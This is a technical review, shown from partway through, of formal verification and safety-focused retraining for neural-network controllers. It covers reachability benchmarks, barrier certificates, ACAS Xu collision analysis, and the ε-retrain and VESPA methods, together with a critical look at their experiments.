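| Robot navigation, robust training, 6 s | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
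| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| CartPole, 10 s | 4 | 500 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

These problems are small. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, far below the largest that step-wise verifiers have handled, and most of the proofs cover only a few seconds. The number of state variables does not reliably indicate difficulty, since CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute but failed on the four-variable docking problem.

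The size of the initial set strongly affects whether a tool can complete a proof. CORA proved CartPole after shrinking each side of the initial box to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor only after shrinking six sides to a hundredth of their length, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. CROWN-Reach covered the full quadrotor box by splitting it into 1,024 parts, which is why it took nearly an hour.

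Sasaki and colleagues suggest that CartPole is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the error can build up over many steps. They attribute the docking failures to the nonlinear safety requirement, which limits speed according to the distance to the other spacecraft. Growing over-approximation may also have contributed, because CORA's simulations of docking looked stable while its computed set grew rapidly, and JuliaReach succeeded once the range of initial velocities was halved.

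Training a policy on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it faster to verify. The two navigation policies have the same architecture and both come from reinforcement learning, but CORA verified the one trained on sets about 180 times faster than the standard one.

The tools are also good at finding real failures. Three of them showed that the airplane controller breaks its requirement and found a failure in the "more robust" of two double-pendulum controllers. CORA first runs random simulations. If one fails, it recomputes that run with reachable sets, so that a rounding error in the simulator can't produce a false counterexample.

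Whether a policy passes a check can depend on how the tool models the policy's interaction with its environment. Most of the tools model the pendulum controller as picking an action every 0.05 seconds and holding it until the next decision, and the controller passes under that model. It fails in immrax, which models it as reacting continuously.

The tools have improved more in speed than in the range of benchmarks they can settle. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but the returning tools could settle almost the same set of benchmarks as before.

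### Proofs without a time limit

A proof over 50 steps says nothing about step 51. To cover unlimited time, a verifier needs an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system cannot leave. A set $I$ is enough to prove safety if it contains all the initial states, contains no unsafe state, and satisfies

$$f(s, \pi(s)) \in I \quad \text{for every } s \in I.$$

The system starts in $I$, and every step from $I$ ends in $I$, so it never leaves. The verifier therefore only has to check one step. In the worked example, $I = [-1, 1]$ maps to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which lies inside $I$, and this proves safety for all time. The bound on that step must still be precise, because interval arithmetic would give $[-1.5, 1.5]$, which does not lie inside $I$, and the proof would fail.

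A *barrier certificate* describes such a set by a function $B$. It must be zero or negative on the initial states and positive on the unsafe ones, and it must never go from zero or below to a positive value. For the car that brakes at up to 8 m/s², at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the wall, a natural choice is

$$B = \frac{v^2}{16} - d,$$

the stopping distance minus the distance available. At 20 m/s and 30 metres, $B$ is $-5$. Under full braking both terms shrink at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant until the car stops. A policy that always brakes fully before $B$ reaches zero therefore never hits the wall. Waiting half a second before braking raises $B$ to $+5$, and the car is doomed. An invariant set of safe states can't contain any doomed states, because from a doomed state the system would eventually become unsafe.

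A related tool for checking reach requirements is the *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves. In the worked example, $V = x^2$ falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so every initial state in $[-1, 1]$ gets within 0.01 of zero by step 7.

Finding the function is the hard part. Engineers can derive one from the physics for a braking car, but for a complicated robot they often train a second neural network to act as the certificate. They then have to prove that this network meets the conditions throughout the relevant region. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such certificates change what has to be verified but do not remove the need for verification. A failed check is also inconclusive, because a different certificate might have worked.

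### Random environments

The same methods apply if the randomness has known limits. Suppose wind shifts the state by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step, so that $x' = 0.5x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$. From $[-1, 1]$ the next set is $[-0.6, 0.6]$, so $[-1, 1]$ is still invariant, and over time the reachable set shrinks towards $[-0.2, 0.2]$. The verifier assumes that the wind may take its worst value at every step.

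Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so every state is possible after one step. No useful region is then safe with certainty, and the verifier has to bound the probability of failure instead. Small risks add up over many steps. If each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 500 steps is 39%. If the risk per step never falls below some fixed positive level, failure is certain in the long run.

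Barrier certificates have a probabilistic version, in which $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not increase *on average* from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of $B$. For example, suppose a tracking error either doubles or drops to zero at each step, with equal probability, and an error of 8 is unsafe. The function $B(x) = x/8$ meets the conditions because the average of $2x/8$ and 0 is $x/8$. If the error starts at 1, the bound is 1/8, which is exactly the probability of three doublings in a row. The bound's reliability depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are.

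### ACAS Xu: from single decisions to collisions

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks appear in VNN-COMP, has been a test case for both kinds of verification. Its original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained the 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated.

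*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked single decisions of these networks. Its solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistency, and splits the neuron into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is necessary, when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This took nearly eight hours. Checking another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is far away, took about 110 hours and timed out on four of the 45 networks. The solver used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

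None of these proofs shows that the aircraft stay apart. An advisory to turn may come too late, and the next advisory may reverse it. Bak and Tran (2022) checked for collisions directly in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

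They worked backwards from the collisions. First they changed the system to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. This gives the network a finite number of possible inputs, so running it on each one replaces the usual verification. Next they divided all the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million cases. For each case they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, kept only the grid cells in which the network would have given the required advisory, and repeated the process. If this leads back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km), where the system switches on, a collision is possible from a normal start. If every case reaches a step where no grid cells remain, the rounded system is safe.

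The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path.

A proof that took 32 minutes shows that the rounded system is safe in a narrower range of conditions, when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof doesn't carry over to the original networks. In the original system, a collision was found at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

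Random simulation would probably have missed that one. An earlier evaluation of the networks had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own assumptions. Each batch contained about 17 collisions when the aircraft flew at the same altitude. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, there were only about seven collisions in all 150 million runs, none with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

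VerticalCAS, a relative of the system, is now one of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. It advises pilots to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay apart for ten one-second steps, starting from a height difference of about 130 feet. The pilot may choose among several accelerations after most advisories, but the tools that attempted the benchmark in 2026 simplified this by fixing a rule for the choice. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried two rules, always picking the middle acceleration and always picking the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, they proved that the aircraft stay apart under both rules. At 22.5 feet per second, they proved it under the first rule and found a near-collision under the second.

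## How does retraining from unsafe states work, and does it make agents safer?

An agent sees few of its own failures in ordinary training, and even fewer as it improves. For example, the lidar robot might tend to hit the wall in one tight corner that it reaches in only one episode in 1,000. PPO and TRPO compute each update from the latest batch of episodes, so most updates use no data from the corner. *VESPA* (2026), which uses a verifier to choose start states, is motivated by the same problem.

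Ten visits also give a poor estimate of which action is best. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so 250 visits would cut the error to a fifth. The simplest way to get 250 visits is to start 250 episodes in the corner.

### Start states chosen for reward

Most earlier work on start states aimed at earning more reward, or earning it sooner. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an informal version of a result that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Let $\rho^*(s)$ be the share of time that the best policy spends in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ the probability that a training episode starts there. The bound on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one is proportional to

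$$\max_s \frac{\rho^*(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

If the best policy spends 2% of its time in a doorway and only 0.01% of episodes start there, the ratio of the two is 200. Starting 1% of episodes there reduces it to 2. Nobody knows in advance where the best policy will go, so spreading the starts widely is a reasonable precaution.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared narrow and broad start-state distributions on simulated walking and running robots. Broad distributions produced more robust policies, but the agents learned more slowly.

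A reverse curriculum starts episodes near the goal and moves the starts further away as training goes on. This helps when the agent earns reward only at the goal, because starting nearby lets it soon get there by luck. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) tested a reverse curriculum that drew start states from demonstrations of the task, at first strongly favouring those near the goal. It also tested drawing uniformly from the demonstrations. With either method, agents learned far more slowly than when start states were chosen by how safe they were, and did not reach a good policy within the training budget. Starting near danger can therefore help an agent learn the task itself.

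*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduces TRPO, including a variant called *vine* that restarts the agent in the middle of an episode. Vine runs the policy, picks some of the states it visits, and resets the simulator to each of them several times. Each time, the agent tries a different action and then follows the policy for a short run. All the runs from one state use the same random numbers, so a difference in outcome comes mostly from the action. This makes the estimates of each action's value much less noisy, but 100 states with four actions each need 400 extra runs for a single update. Vine also restarts only in states the current policy has just visited, so it gives the agent little training in states it seldom reaches.

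Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states the agent has seen and returns to the least visited ones to explore from there. It does not distinguish dangerous states from ones that are merely remote.

### Restarting where the policy does badly

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) adapted the archive idea to safety. Its method, RARE, pauses training every 10,000 episodes and runs simulations from each archived state to estimate how likely the policy is to reach the goal without crashing. It then concentrates training on the states with the largest *regret*, the gap between the best result recorded so far for similar states and the current result.

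RARE was tested on Racetrack, in which a car has to cross a grid without hitting a wall and its attempts to change speed sometimes fail at random. On one map, agents trained by ordinary deep Q-learning reached the goal with probability 0.5, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.74 for RARE. RARE did better than the other methods on the harder maps and about as well on an easier one. The averages leave out runs in which the agent never found the goal, so they may overstate the performance of methods that often failed completely.

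An earlier method from the same group also started more episodes from states where evaluation had shown poor results, but it chose only among the task's usual start states. RARE and ε-retrain can start an episode from any state the simulator can restore.

### How ε-retrain works

ε-retrain, the method of Marzari and colleagues, needs no separate evaluation stage. It records violations as they happen during training and starts later episodes close to them.

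When the simulator returns a positive cost, which signals a violation, the algorithm takes the agent's observation from one step earlier and widens each number in it into an interval of width $\omega$. With $\omega = 0.05$, a clear beam that reads almost 1 becomes $[0.95, 1]$, and a beam that reads 0.055 becomes $[0.03, 0.08]$. The resulting box of observations is called a *retrain area*.

The algorithm then looks for a similar area in its list. The distance between two intervals is the gap between their lower ends or the gap between their upper ends, whichever is larger:

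$$d\bigl([a, b], [a', b']\bigr) = \max\bigl(|a - a'|,\, |b - b'|\bigr).$$

Two areas merge if this distance is at most $\beta$ for every observed number. The merged interval runs from the smaller lower end to the larger upper end. Here is an example with two lidar beams and the settings from the navigation experiment, $\omega = 0.025$ and $\beta = 0.03$:

| | Beam 1 | Beam 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area already in the list | $[0.030, 0.055]$ | $[0.400, 0.425]$ |
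| Area from a new collision | $[0.050, 0.075]$ | $[0.390, 0.415]$ |
| Distance | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Merged area | $[0.030, 0.075]$ | $[0.390, 0.425]$ |

Suppose a third collision gives $[0.065, 0.090]$ for beam 1 and $[0.400, 0.425]$ for beam 2. For beam 1, the lower ends of this area and the merged area differ by 0.035, so the third area stays separate, although it would have merged with the second one alone. Since every new area has width $\omega$, merging can never stretch an interval beyond $\omega + \beta$, which is 0.055 here, however many collisions are merged.

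Merging also affects how often the agent practises each kind of failure. The algorithm chooses each area with equal probability, so a corner with 200 similar collisions gets about as many restarts as one with two. Without merging, the first corner would get a hundred times as many.

Finally, the algorithm draws the next episode's start state from a randomly chosen retrain area with probability $\varepsilon$, and from the ordinary start-state distribution otherwise. In the experiments, $\varepsilon$ began at 1 and fell linearly to 0.5 over the first three quarters of training. If episodes are equally long, about 69% of them start in retrain areas.

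Marzari and colleagues argue for lowering $\varepsilon$ towards zero so that the agent does not keep training on a bad distribution of start states. But after comparing minimum values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, they chose 0.5, so their agents still started half their episodes in retrain areas at the end of training. The algorithm also never checks whether the policy still fails in a retrain area, so the agent may keep practising in areas where it stopped failing long before.

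The simulator has to turn a retrain area back into a state it can start from. This is easy if the observations determine the state, but a box of lidar readings may include combinations that match no position in the room. *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds* (2021) addresses a similar problem when training simulated characters to copy recorded movements. Poor recordings can supply physically infeasible start states, so the method gradually moves its start states towards feasible ones. It also starts more episodes where a movement tends to fail.

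### What the improvement bound covers

Marzari and colleagues prove that ε-retrain keeps TRPO's guarantee of steady improvement. The original guarantee, from Schulman and colleagues, compares an old policy $\pi$ with a new one $\pi'$:

$$J_R(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C\, D_{\max}(\pi, \pi'), \qquad C = \frac{4k\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward, as before, except that a reward arriving $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. $L_\pi(\pi')$ is a prediction of the new policy's reward, assuming that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. $D_{\max}$ is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The *advantage* of an action in a state is how much more or less reward the policy can expect after taking it than it usually gets from that state, and $k$ is the largest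 advantage in absolute value.

The right-hand side equals $J_R(\pi)$ when $\pi' = \pi$, so an algorithm that picks the $\pi'$ that maximizes it never lowers the expected reward.

ε-retrain replaces $k$ in this bound with $(1-\varepsilon)k + \varepsilon k'$, where $k'$ is the largest advantage in episodes that start in retrain areas. If $k = 10$, $k' = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the combined value is 8, and the new policy's reward is guaranteed to be closer to the prediction.

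The worst-case part of this claim holds. TRPO's theorem puts no condition on where episodes start, so it already applies to a mixture of ordinary starts and retrain areas, provided $k$ is the maximum over all states. The claim of a tighter bound requires $k' \le k$. One step of the proof is circular because it assumes this inequality, but the paper also gives a valid reason for it. If ordinary starts cover the whole state space, they include the retrain areas.

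In practice they may not be. The ε-retrain experiments include HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and *Learning to Locomote* describes its usual start-state distribution as narrow. A widened retrain area can contain states that no ordinary episode would reach, and the advantages there could be larger than $k$.

The guarantee also applies to reward averaged over the mixed starts, so it can hold even when the policy gets worse at the task it will face in use. Suppose an update raises the average reward for starts in retrain areas from 20 to 30 but lowers it for ordinary starts from 100 to 96. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the mixed average still rises from 60 to 63. The guarantee covers safety only if the reward accounts for it. In HalfCheetah, the agent gets more reward for running faster, so a policy can improve its reward by breaking the speed limit if the penalty is small.

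The theorem also can't guarantee any improvement at the step size used in the experiments. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is $39{,}600k$. (The ε-retrain paper's final formula has $1-\gamma^2$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^2$, which would give $199k$, but this is probably a misprint because the lemma it relies on has the correct term.) The experiments used a target KL divergence of about 0.01 per update. If that were the largest divergence in any state, the bound would subtract $396k$, while the largest gain that $L_\pi$ could predict is $100k$.

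Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the average divergence because the theoretical constant would force tiny steps. This works well, but the proof no longer applies. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the theory does not hold for most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms, so the case for ε-retrain depends on its experiments.

### Is one step back early enough?

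For the car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, starting an episode one step before the impact is much too late. At ten actions a second, the car is then at most 2 metres from the wall. Full braking from there reduces the speed at impact only to about 19 m/s, so the crash is unavoidable. The agent could learn to prevent the crash by braking only if episodes started at least 13 steps before the impact.

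Doomed start states waste time and also raise the Lagrangian penalty. If a third of the retrain areas are doomed and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a sixth of all episodes break the requirement whatever the agent does. The penalty rises in response to this unavoidable cost, which may make the agent needlessly cautious in other states.

*Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same difficulty in training a walking exoskeleton to recover from pushes. Ideally, the start states would cover every state from which the robot can recover, but nobody knows that set in advance. Random sampling produces many states from which it can't recover, which can make learning unstable. The method instead takes start states from planned walking and standing movements and adds a little noise.

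RARE offers another way to avoid training from doomed states. It ranks states by regret, which is the gap between the best result recorded near a state and the current policy's result from it. Suppose the policy reaches the goal from state A with probability 0.3 and from state B with probability 0. If the best result recorded near A is 0.8 and the best near B is 0, A has a regret of 0.5 and B has none, so training concentrates on A. Gros and colleagues tested this on a Racetrack map they built, in which random failures to accelerate limit how well any policy can do from one narrow passage. When they ranked states by poor performance alone, the agents trained there too much. Agents trained using regret reached the goal significantly more often.

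However, using regret can lead to the opposite mistake. A difficult but solvable state also has a best result of 0 until the agent first succeeds near it, so after the first evaluation it looks the same as a doomed state.

ε-retrain has no test of this kind, and Marzari and colleagues always go back exactly one step. That is probably enough for most of their tasks. The navigation robot's actions set its speed and turning rate directly, so it can stop or turn almost at once. The recorded observations contain the lidar readings and the position of the target but not the robot's speed, so a restarted robot may also begin more slowly than the one that crashed. In the running tasks the violation is exceeding a speed limit, and a robot that runs slightly too fast can slow down. None of these tasks resembles a heavy vehicle that needs seconds to stop.

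### Violations during training

Marzari and colleagues tested ε-retrain on four simulated tasks:

- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without exceeding 0.74 m/s.
- In HalfCheetah, the limit is 3.21 m/s.
- In the power-network task, the agent controls generators and storage to supply three loads without breaking the network's operating limits.
- In navigation, a wheeled robot uses lidar to reach targets without collisions.

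The experiments tested PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrangian penalty, and then all four with ε-retrain added. Running these eight algorithms on four tasks with 50 random seeds each took 1,600 training runs. Earlier papers on these algorithms typically used three to ten runs per method. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and all the runs together took about 240 hours of computing.

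In the versions without a Lagrangian penalty, the agents lost a small fixed amount of reward for each violation. ε-retrain clearly reduced violations in Hopper and HalfCheetah. It also reduced reward, as expected, because these tasks reward speed and the safety limit restricts it. In the power network, agents trained with ε-retrain were safer and learned faster. In navigation, PPO had fewer collisions and higher reward with ε-retrain. TRPO had about the same number of collisions with or without ε-retrain, but earned more reward with it.

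For the Lagrangian algorithms, the paper reports the average fraction of training steps at which agents violated the constraint:

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power network | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| with ε-retrain | 0.04 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| with ε-retrain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

These fractions most likely measure the share of training that agents spent with their cost above the allowed limit. They almost certainly don't count individual unsafe steps, because a HalfCheetah agent that never broke the speed limit would have no retrain areas, and ε-retrain would have had no effect. The limits are also fairly loose. In navigation, an agent can be in collision for up to 20 of the 500 steps in an episode and still meet the limit.

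Violations fell in the running tasks, which is surprising for a method that keeps sending agents back to the point of failure. This may be because slowing down is easy to learn, and the agent learns it sooner when it practises at the speed limit. Violations rose in the power network, and Marzari and colleagues attribute this to restarting the agent while the network is unstable. Some of the increase may simply come from the harder start states, because the two versions of each algorithm practised on different mixes of situations.

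The final policy matters more to someone who trains in simulation. All the Lagrangian algorithms met their limits by the end of training, with or without ε-retrain. On the two running tasks, the versions without ε-retrain earned more reward, perhaps because breaking the limit during training let them explore more. Agents with ε-retrain learned to manage the power network effectively, while the ordinary Lagrangian agents did not. In navigation, the final costs were similar, and ε-retrain gave higher rewards.

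The experiments don't fully separate the benefit of restarting near violations from the benefit of restarting in varied places. The closest comparison is with vine, which did about as well as ordinary TRPO but needed more simulator steps. A fuller test would give another group of agents the same number of restarts, but from states picked at random from their past episodes.

### Checking the finished policies

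For the navigation task, Marzari and colleagues also measured the violating share in three retrain areas. Verification played no part in training. They used a verifier afterwards to find the share of each area in which the policy chose a speed and turning rate high enough to cause a collision. The table shows the averages over all runs:

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% | 0.017% | 0.59% |
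| with ε-retrain | 0.007% | 0.011% | 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% | 0.69% | 0.8% |
| with ε-retrain | 0.014% | 0.67% | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.013% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| with ε-retrain | 0.006% | 0% | 0.012% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.00005% | 0.012% | 0.58% |
| with ε-retrain | 0.0004% | 0.007% | 0.46% |

The share was lower with ε-retrain in ten of the twelve comparisons. With PPO it fell substantially, by more than 60% in area 3. With plain TRPO it barely changed in two areas and rose by a quarter in the third. The paper doesn't report how much the shares varied between runs, so a difference such as 0.015% against 0.014% could easily be due to chance.

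The choice of areas favours ε-retrain because all three came from the training of ε-retrain agents, which had practised in similar situations, while the other agents had not. A fairer test would include dangerous regions that neither group had practised in. Even the worst policy trained without ε-retrain made a safe choice in more than 99% of each area, so the unsafe shares were also small to begin with.

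The last experiment moved the policies from simulation to a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot. Marzari and colleagues compared TRPO with and without ε-retrain in several difficult situations, some with part of the lidar covered. They report that, as they expected, an agent that had met few dangerous situations in training drove straight at the target and collided, while one trained with ε-retrain took a longer, safer route.

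The researchers don't report how many trials they ran or how many ended in a collision. They also chose the situations themselves and tested the policies that had done best in verification. The results show that a policy retrained from unsafe states can work on a real robot and avoid some collisions that an ordinary policy does not, but they don't show how often either policy fails. The difference is also hard to attribute to fewer collisions in simulation, because the two versions of TRPO ended up with similar costs there.

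### Resets, cost signals and other algorithms

Marzari and colleagues list three requirements. The first is a simulator that can reset to a chosen state. On a real machine, something has to bring the robot back to the start state. When the environment has no reset function, Gros and colleagues suggest training a second policy to drive the agent there. But the agent could crash on the way.

ε-retrain also requires a cost signal, so it creates no retrain areas for hazards that the designer left out of the cost function. Nor does it create any for failures that the agent never happens to run into. In the tight corner from the start of this section, the robot must crash at least once before ε-retrain can help.

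The remaining requirement is that states near a recorded violation are also risky. This seems reasonable for a robot, since moving a few centimetres along a wall hardly changes the danger. In a power network, however, a small change in one quantity can have a large effect on the others. For the power-network task, the method used $\omega = 0$ and returned to the exact values recorded before the violation, so each area began as a single point.

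A 2026 extension of ε-retrain covers value-based methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn the value of each action in each state and choose the action with the highest value. The extension includes a proof that ε-retrain preserves these methods' convergence properties without further assumptions. For example, in a small problem with a separate table entry for each state and action, Q-learning finds the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. Extra starts in retrain areas change how often it updates each entry, but not the correct values. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a deep Q-learning agent will converge.

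## What is gained when a verifier chooses the states to retrain from?

A verifier can find a failure before the agent runs into it, which ε-retrain cannot do. In the verify-and-retrain loop, the agent trains on extra episodes that begin at or shortly before the verifier's counterexamples, and the verifier then checks the new policy. The loop ends when the verifier proves the policy safe or the budget runs out. Without such a loop, a developer whose policy fails the check has to train another one and hope that it passes. König, Marton and colleagues designed the method in *VESPA* to avoid this.

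### Failures too rare to sample

In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns one point per step, up to 500, until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. Policies that score close to 500 can still fail verification, even though the reward covers the whole safety requirement. König and colleagues took six policies that averaged at least 490 points and tried to verify each one for 200 steps. None passed, and for one the proof reached only 27 steps.

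An "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, so they also ran simulations to look for real failures. One of the six policies failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. A test would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

In further training from ordinary starts, each episode is still just as unlikely to begin at a failing start. The VESPA experiments allow up to 1.1 million steps of retraining per CartPole policy, or about 5,500 episodes of 200 steps. The chance that even one of those episodes begins at a failing start is below 0.1%. König and colleagues did not retrain this policy, which came from VIPER, an older method that copies a neural network's decisions into a decision tree. The example therefore shows how rare a failure can be, but not whether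 the loop could fix it.

### From a violation back to a start state

VESPA works on decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, as in "if the pole leans right by more than 1 degree and the cart is moving left, push right". PPO can train these trees directly. The trees in the experiments make at most seven comparisons per decision, so they have at most 128 endpoints, or leaves. Each leaf assigns a single action to a box of states.

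This makes the policy's part of the reachability calculation exact. The verifier starts with a box of possible start states and cuts it wherever it crosses a threshold, so that the policy takes a single action in each piece. It then applies the physics to each piece with interval arithmetic, which gives a slightly oversized box for the next step. VESPA can also use zonotopes, which handle linear physics exactly. However, the pieces of a cut zonotope are generally not zonotopes, so the verifier has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues chose boxes for CartPole, where the policy often switches actions, and zonotopes for a second task, MountainCar, where position and speed are closely linked.

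The number of boxes can grow exponentially. If every box crosses one threshold at each step, a single box becomes more than a million after 20 steps. The verifier drops any box that lies inside another with the same action, which loses no information, but long CartPole proofs still run out of memory.

VESPA records the actions that led to each box. When a box overlaps the unsafe region, VESPA takes the overlapping part and undoes those actions one by one. Suppose a robot moves 0.1 metres left or right on each step, any position beyond 1 metre is unsafe, and after three steps to the right the robot may be anywhere in $[0.95, 1.05]$. The unsafe part is $[1, 1.05]$. Undoing the three steps gives $[0.7, 0.75]$, where the robot still has time to turn back.

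In CartPole, VESPA goes back 10 steps (a fifth of a second), which König and colleagues chose after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14. ε-retrain goes back only one step. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it fails if it doesn't reach the hilltop within 200 steps. The mistake could be anywhere in the episode, so VESPA goes back to the start. Neither setting guarantees that the agent can still avoid failure. A region 10 steps before the pole falls may contain states from which no sequence of actions can prevent the fall, and VESPA has no test for them.

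Half of the new episodes then begin in counterexample regions and half begin at ordinary starts, so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle common situations. Each region is equally likely to be chosen, as in ε-retrain. After 100,000 PPO training steps, the verifier checks the new policy. In CartPole, the new policy replaces the old one only if its proof reaches at least as many steps as the old policy's. Otherwise, VESPA discards the new policy and retrains the old one with a different random seed.

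### How much do the counterexamples add?

More training might improve a policy wherever the episodes start. To find out how much the counterexamples contribute, König and colleagues ran a control with the same training algorithm, verifier and rule for accepting a new policy, but started every episode from an ordinary starting state.

The table shows the average number of CartPole steps that the verifier proved safe, across 48 runs of each method, and how many runs had run out of memory by then.

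| Rounds of retraining | VESPA: steps | Control: steps | VESPA: out of memory | Control: out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | 85.1 | 74.5 | 26 | 14 |
| 3 | 86.2 | 76.9 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 37 | 16 |
| 11 | 92.7 | 85.2 | 40 | 26 |

By the last round, VESPA had gained 28.9 steps and the control 21.4, so about three quarters of the improvement came without any counterexamples. The final gap of 7.5 steps is hard to interpret because most VESPA runs ran out of memory. For those runs, the recorded number is only the point the proof had reached, and the policy may be safe for longer. Neither method proved a policy safe for all 200 steps in any run.

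The early rounds are better evidence. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs of runs and behind in 5, and the other 17 were tied or impossible to rank. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would come up about once in 5,000 experiments. The early advantage is probably real, even though the pairs are not fully independent. The 24 starting policies came from only 12 training runs, each used with and without a step that removes redundant branches.

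The counterexamples mainly saved time. VESPA reached 85 steps after two rounds, while the control needed ten. The eight extra rounds used 800,000 simulator steps and eight verifications, which would take 24 minutes at the median of three minutes each. That is a small saving for CartPole but would matter more with a slow simulator.

In MountainCar, the verifier divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 intervals and checked each one. On average, the original policies provably reached the hilltop from 55.7% of the intervals, and none provably did so from all of them. Within five rounds, 53 of 60 VESPA runs had a policy that provably reached the hilltop from every starting position, compared with 46 of 60 control runs. Both methods raised the average reward from 84 to 92.

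This difference could be due to chance. Both runs ended with a proof in 42 pairs, only VESPA's did in 11, only the control's did in 4, and neither did in 3. Even if the runs were independent, two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. The runs were not independent, because the 60 pairs began from only six distinct policies.

A smaller benefit makes sense in MountainCar because failures were common. At first, 44% of the starting positions lacked a proof, so the control drew about 44% of its episodes from them, while VESPA drew about 72%. Once only 1% of positions lack a proof, the control draws 1% of its episodes from them and VESPA draws about 50%. Counterexamples should therefore help most when the policy is already good and its remaining failures are rare.

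The experiment doesn't measure everything the verifier contributes, because the control also used the verifier to reject new policies that were worse. Training further with no checks might have done worse than the control, and the unchecked policy could have become less safe between rounds.

### Counterexamples that are not real

Restarting episodes from a false counterexample doesn't make a later proof wrong, but it does waste training time.

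False counterexamples were rare in MountainCar. König and colleagues ran 1,024 simulations from each of 2,737 intervals of starting positions that lacked a proof. In 2,698 of these intervals (98.6%), at least one simulated car failed to reach the hilltop.

The results for CartPole look worse. For a set of trained policies, the part of the start region that led to the first reported violation was divided into 16 smaller boxes, and each box was verified separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every box stayed safe beyond the step of the reported violation. The violation at that step was therefore false, though the policy may still have failed later.

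They conclude that false counterexamples do not hurt training, since VESPA beat the control despite them. VESPA's result shows that the counterexamples help on balance, but a more precise verifier might choose better start states. False counterexamples also make the CartPole numbers harder to interpret, because the count of proved steps can rise when a policy becomes safer or when it becomes easier to verify.

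*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) deals with false counterexamples by using a finer grid wherever the check fails. The grid divides the state space into cells. The neural network receives the edges of the current cell instead of the exact state, so it gives the same action everywhere in the cell. The verifier can then treat the network as a lookup table, whatever its size. It works out which cells can follow each cell, and a model checker tests the requirement by examining every path through the resulting map.

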